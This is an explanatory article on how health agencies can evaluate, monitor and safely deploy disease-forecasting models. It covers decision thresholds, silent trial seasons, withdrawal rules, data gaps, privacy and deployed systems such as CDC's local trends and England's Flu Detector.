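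People will still assess threats in Europe's next system for this kind of surveillance. The EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, plans to introduce Epi+, a multilingual platform for detecting and assessing new threats, in nine pilot countries in 2027. According to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026), 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts met in Rome in November 2026 to train for Epi+.

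## Using a model in a health agency

A model is useful to a health agency only if its estimates change what the agency does. A hospital might hire extra staff, a press office might bring forward its vaccine messages, or a mosquito-control team might spray a district. The official in charge should work out the consequences of each kind of error before asking how accurate the model is.

### Decisions and the cost of errors

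Extra hospital staff are expensive if the patients don't come, but a shortage can delay treatment and force hospitals to cancel operations. Vaccine messages cost little, so an agency can send them on weaker evidence, although people may ignore later appeals if the early ones prove unnecessary. Mosquito control needs months of notice, and treating the wrong district uses up insecticide needed elsewhere.

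Suppose extra staff for one week cost 20,000 and would prevent a loss of 200,000 if there were a shortage. If the probability of a shortage is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × 200,000. The agency should therefore act when

p > cost of acting ÷ avoidable loss = 20,000 ÷ 200,000 = 10%

The agency should count only the losses that the action can prevent. If the extra staff would prevent half of the loss, the probability threshold rises to 20%. If the forecast comes too late to hire anyone, the avoidable loss is zero and the agency should not spend the money, however high the probability.

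A badly calibrated model leads to wrong decisions near this threshold. If it gives a probability of 5% when the true figure is 15%, the agency does nothing and has an expected loss of 30,000, which is 10,000 more than the staff would have cost. If it gives 15% when the truth is 5%, the agency spends 20,000 to avoid an expected loss of 10,000. But a model that gives 40% when the truth is 60% does no harm here, because the agency acts either way.

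Forecasts usually come as prediction intervals, which an agency can use in the same way. An 80% interval should leave 10% of outcomes above its upper end. A hospital with 100 beds for influenza patients and a threshold of 10% should therefore act when the upper end exceeds 100, even if the central estimate is 70. If the intervals are too narrow and 20% of outcomes actually exceed the upper end, the hospital will not spend 20,000 until its expected loss exceeds 40,000.

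A low average error does not guarantee good decisions. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, point out that repeating the last value often gives the most accurate forecast but is of little use for planning, because it never predicts a rise. They therefore also measured whether forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations in 60 Pennsylvania counties were consistently too low or too late. A language model that forecast the numbers directly did not consistently beat simple statistical methods.

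### A silent season

Before acting on a model's forecasts, the agency should test it for at least one season. During the test, staff produce a forecast every week on the real schedule but make decisions as before. Afterwards, they can calculate what acting on the forecasts would have cost. The table gives an invented example that uses the same costs and covers 30 weeks with three shortages.

| Rule | Weeks with extra staff | Shortages prevented | Total cost |
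|---|---|---|---|
| Never hire | 0 | 0 | 600,000 |
| Always hire | 30 | 3 | 600,000 |
| Current practice | 5 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Follow the model | 6 | 2 | 320,000 |

The model would have saved 180,000 compared with current practice. But if it had detected one shortage instead of two, the total would have been 520,000 and the saving would have disappeared. A single season with a few shortages is weak evidence, so the agency should also test the model on earlier seasons, using data as first reported.

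Seasons also differ too much for one to be representative. In October 2026, *Outbreak Outlook* (Rivers, 2026) reported the earliest start to a US influenza season in years, with emergency visits about six weeks ahead of the previous year. A silent trial run only in 2025–26 would not have shown how a model handles such an early rise.

Every week, the program should save the forecast with all its intervals, the time, the model version and the exact input data. Without the inputs, staff can't tell later whether a bad forecast came from the model or from counts the authorities have since revised. Plank and colleagues supplied weekly reports to New Zealand's health agencies from May to October 2025, then compared their original results with an analysis of the complete data. They judged the live results reasonably good and identified improvements for the next winter.

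If the model passes the trial, the agency should publish the model's uncertainty intervals along with its central estimates, and state the date of the latest official data. Otherwise readers may mistake an estimate for a count.

### Monitoring, fallback and withdrawal

The agency should decide before launch what would make it retrain or withdraw the model, because officials who already rely on the model may be tempted to explain away each week of poor forecasts. The limits below are examples that an agency would adjust to its own data.

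| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| An outside signal is missing, or its past values have changed | Publish the version without that signal |
| Over eight weeks, the model has a larger error than the version without outside signals | Publish the simpler version and look for drift |
| At least 5 of the last 20 outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals | Widen the intervals or retrain the model |
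| Over eight weeks, every version has a larger error than the persistence baseline | Withdraw the forecasts |

The coverage limit balances false alarms against missed faults. If 90% intervals are correct and the weeks are independent, at least 5 of 20 outcomes will fall outside them only about 4% of the time. If the intervals cover only 70% of outcomes, the same limit detects the fault about 76% of the time. One unexpected surge can cause several misses in a row, so staff should look at the individual weeks before they retrain the model. Twenty weeks is also most of an influenza season, so the agency also needs to track the size of errors.

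Retraining can make a model worse, particularly if the most recent data are unusual. Staff should run the new version on the saved inputs from past weeks, and replace the old version only if the new one does better on weeks it was not trained on.

The fallback version of the model must run every week from the start. If staff first try it when a signal disappears, as Twitter data did for many projects when free access ended, nobody will know how accurate it is. One named person should have the authority to switch versions or stop publication.

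### People and places missing from the data

The people at greatest risk may be nearly absent from search and social media data. In England, the hospital admission rate for influenza in the week to 14 December 2025 was 64.6 per 100,000 among people aged 85 and over, compared with 10.3 for all ages, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2025). Many people of that age seldom search the internet or post on social media. Young children don't either, although parents may search on their behalf. In mid-October 2026, visits for influenza-like illness made up 6.6% of US outpatient visits by children under five and 2.1% for all ages, as Rivers reported.

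Poorer people may have less internet access, and so appear less often in search and social media data. In countries where they avoid doctors because of the cost, they are also missing from the official count. A network trained on that count won't learn how many of them are ill, even if they search for their symptoms.

Researchers have measured some differences in accuracy and data coverage between languages and places. GPT-5 detected symptoms less accurately in Lao posts than in Japanese ones, and Google's privacy rules hid searches about smell and taste for most US hospital regions in 2020. Makkuni and Joshi excluded seven Pennsylvania counties for missing or irregular data. Where a county had no value for an outside signal, they used the state's value, which can hide a local outbreak.

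Weather stations leave gaps, especially in mountains, where rain and temperature can differ between neighbouring valleys. Official data have gaps too. New Zealand's influenza and RSV forecasts relied on four hospitals in the Auckland area serving about 23% of the population, so they could miss an epidemic that started elsewhere.

A low overall error can hide poor forecasts for a small group. Suppose forecasts are off by 10% for a city with 950 admissions and by 60% for a rural district with 50. The combined error is 125 of 1,000 admissions, or 12.5%, which looks acceptable. Yet Makkuni and Joshi argue that even small errors can do more harm in the rural district, because its hospital may have few spare beds. The agency should report accuracy separately by age and place, and by income and language where it can. If a group has too little data for a reliable estimate, it is better to publish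 no estimate than to present the national trend as local.

### Privacy in small areas

Local estimates are useful, but a count of two cases in a village can reveal who is ill. UKHSA replaces some small counts with "below 5", but this does not always hide them. If a county reports 23 cases and its three districts report 12, 8 and "below 5", anyone can subtract to find that the last district had three. The agency must then hide another district's figure, or combine districts or weeks.

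When a health agency hides counts from one to four, the developer must not enter them as zeros. If 100 districts each have three cases, that mistake removes 300 cases from the training data. The developer can instead train on larger areas or specify that each hidden count lies between one and four.

Search companies usually supply totals for many people, but a social media post may identify its author and reveal an illness. An agency can reduce this privacy risk by counting posts each week and then deleting the text. Deleting the text makes errors harder to investigate, because staff can't run a better classifier on the deleted posts. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weekly counts and the classifier permanently, and a small, access-restricted sample of posts for a fixed period.

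### When official reporting weakens

An agency can trust a model least when official reporting is failing, which is also when the model seems most valuable. Suppose hospitals admit 1,000 patients a week when there are 200 flu searches per million. If hospitals that account for 40% of admissions then stop reporting, the official count falls to 600 even though just as many people are ill.

Suppose 200 searches normally correspond to 1,000 admissions, but incomplete official figures record only 600. If the developer retrains the model on these figures, its estimates will match them but be 40% too low. If the developer does not retrain it, it will still correctly estimate 1,000, but this will appear to be 67% too high, and the agency may withdraw the model. Error and coverage checks can't show which estimate is correct, because they use the same incomplete count.

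Gradual losses of data are harder to notice than interruptions like those in US reporting in 2024 and 2025. In England, roughly 75% of hospital trusts supplied data to the mandatory influenza and COVID-19 collections in 2023–24, according to UKHSA's *Data quality report*. An agency can limit the effect of missing data by tracking a fixed group of hospitals that always report.

A population survey provides a more independent check and includes people who never see a doctor. In the winter of 2023–24, people in England and Scotland who had taken part in an earlier infection survey reported the results of home COVID-19 tests. UKHSA's *National Influenza and COVID-19 Report* gives the estimated share of people infected as 1.8% on 29 November and 4.2% on 13 December.

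### Systems in use

Health officials receive neural network forecasts mainly through ensembles such as FluSight's. Several agencies have also used or tested their own models, but most of these are simpler than neural networks. None of the versions described below uses social media posts, although Flu Detector's developers in England also tried estimating illness from tweets.

| System | Data | Method | Status |
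|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's local trends, United States | Emergency-department visits | Smooth statistical curves | Running in December 2026 |
| Flu Detector, England | Google searches; trained on doctors' reports | Gaussian process | In the December 2024 report, not in that of 18 December 2025 |
| COVID-19 search score, England | Google searches and news coverage | Weighted average | In the January 2024 report, not in that of December 2024 |
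| Winter programme, New Zealand | Cases and hospital admissions | Statistical curves and a transmission model | Weekly reports in winter 2025 |
| School attendance model, Louisville | Wastewater and weather | Predictive model | Tested in 2025–26 |

CDC launched its local website in early October 2026, as WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reported. It covers influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the estimates come from emergency-department visits, without searches, posts or weather data. The program first corrects for late reports and projects visits two weeks ahead. It then shifts the curve back by the usual time between infection and visit, and calculates

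Rₜ = new infections on day t ÷ weighted sum of infections on earlier days

Rₜ is the number of new infections divided by a weighted sum of earlier infections, where the weights reflect how long people usually take to infect others. If there are 120 new infections and the weighted sum is 100, Rₜ is 1.2 and infections are growing. The CDC labels an area "growing" if the probability that Rₜ exceeds 1 is above 90%, and "likely growing" if it is between 75% and 90%.

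This probability describes whether an epidemic is growing, not how large it is. Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*, reported a probability above 99% that influenza was growing in Missouri, where hospitals had admitted 34 people with it in the first week of October. A hospital manager can't use that 99% in the cost and loss rule, which needs the probability of a shortage. In *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, CDC advises readers to use the trends alongside measures of how much disease there is.

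CDC says the tool identifies peaks earlier than previous approaches, by two to three weeks for states and up to a week and a half for communities. The evaluation in its description of the method tested predictions of emergency visits one week ahead, not how early the tool identifies peaks. In the 2024–25 season, the new method predicted these visits at least as well as the old one. CDC also cites a study with New Mexico in which the trend categories gave early notice of rising COVID-19 in May 2024, but that study used the old method.

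CDC's safeguards are a good model for other agencies. CDC checks the total number of reported visits for signs that a hospital has stopped reporting, and withholds estimates when the problem is widespread. It also withholds an area's estimate if the area had no visits for the disease on more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks. For areas with little data, the model also uses data from other areas, especially those linked by commuting. This makes the estimates more stable but can mask an outbreak confined to one small area.

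England has used search data for longer. UKHSA (2020) explained that many people with influenza never see a doctor but may look for advice online. Its predecessor, Public Health England, worked with University College London (UCL) on Flu Detector, which estimates the daily rate of influenza-like illness (ILI) from a 10–15% sample of Google searches. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases its estimates on similar past data. It was designed to match general practitioners' consultation rates, so it does not directly measure illness in people who never see a doctor.

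*Daily Google Search Queries* (Owens, Pebody and colleagues, 2018) assessed what the search-based estimates added to Public Health England's other systems in 2017–18, the first season after the training data ended. In its submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, UCL wrote that the estimates had supported the recommendation to start prescribing antiviral drugs to people at risk. That would be a clear case of search data informing a decision, but UCL had an incentive to report it because the assessment rewards universities for showing such influence.

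UKHSA lists no training data for Flu Detector after the 2016–17 season. It also notes that people's readiness to consult a GP has changed since the pandemic. A model trained only on older seasons may therefore overestimate or underestimate how many consultations now accompany a given number of searches.

Officials could compare Flu Detector with other data, which was useful at Christmas 2023. In the last week of December, its estimate stayed below the usual threshold for influenza activity, and the GP rate fell from 7.7 to 4.9 per 100,000. Yet influenza admissions rose from 5.1 to 6.8 per 100,000. Many GP surgeries close over the holiday, so the lower GP rate was poor evidence that influenza was declining.

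UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* included Flu Detector in December 2024, but the report of 18 December 2025 did not. Officials could still follow that winter's epidemic through consultations, laboratory tests and hospital admissions.

The health department in Louisville, Kentucky, and its partners have tried using weather data to predict school attendance. Parsch and Anderson (2026), in *Using Wastewater Surveillance, Partnerships, and Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health Response*, describe the model, which combines weather data with wastewater measurements. A school can use such a forecast to arrange substitute teachers, which costs little if the forecast is wrong.
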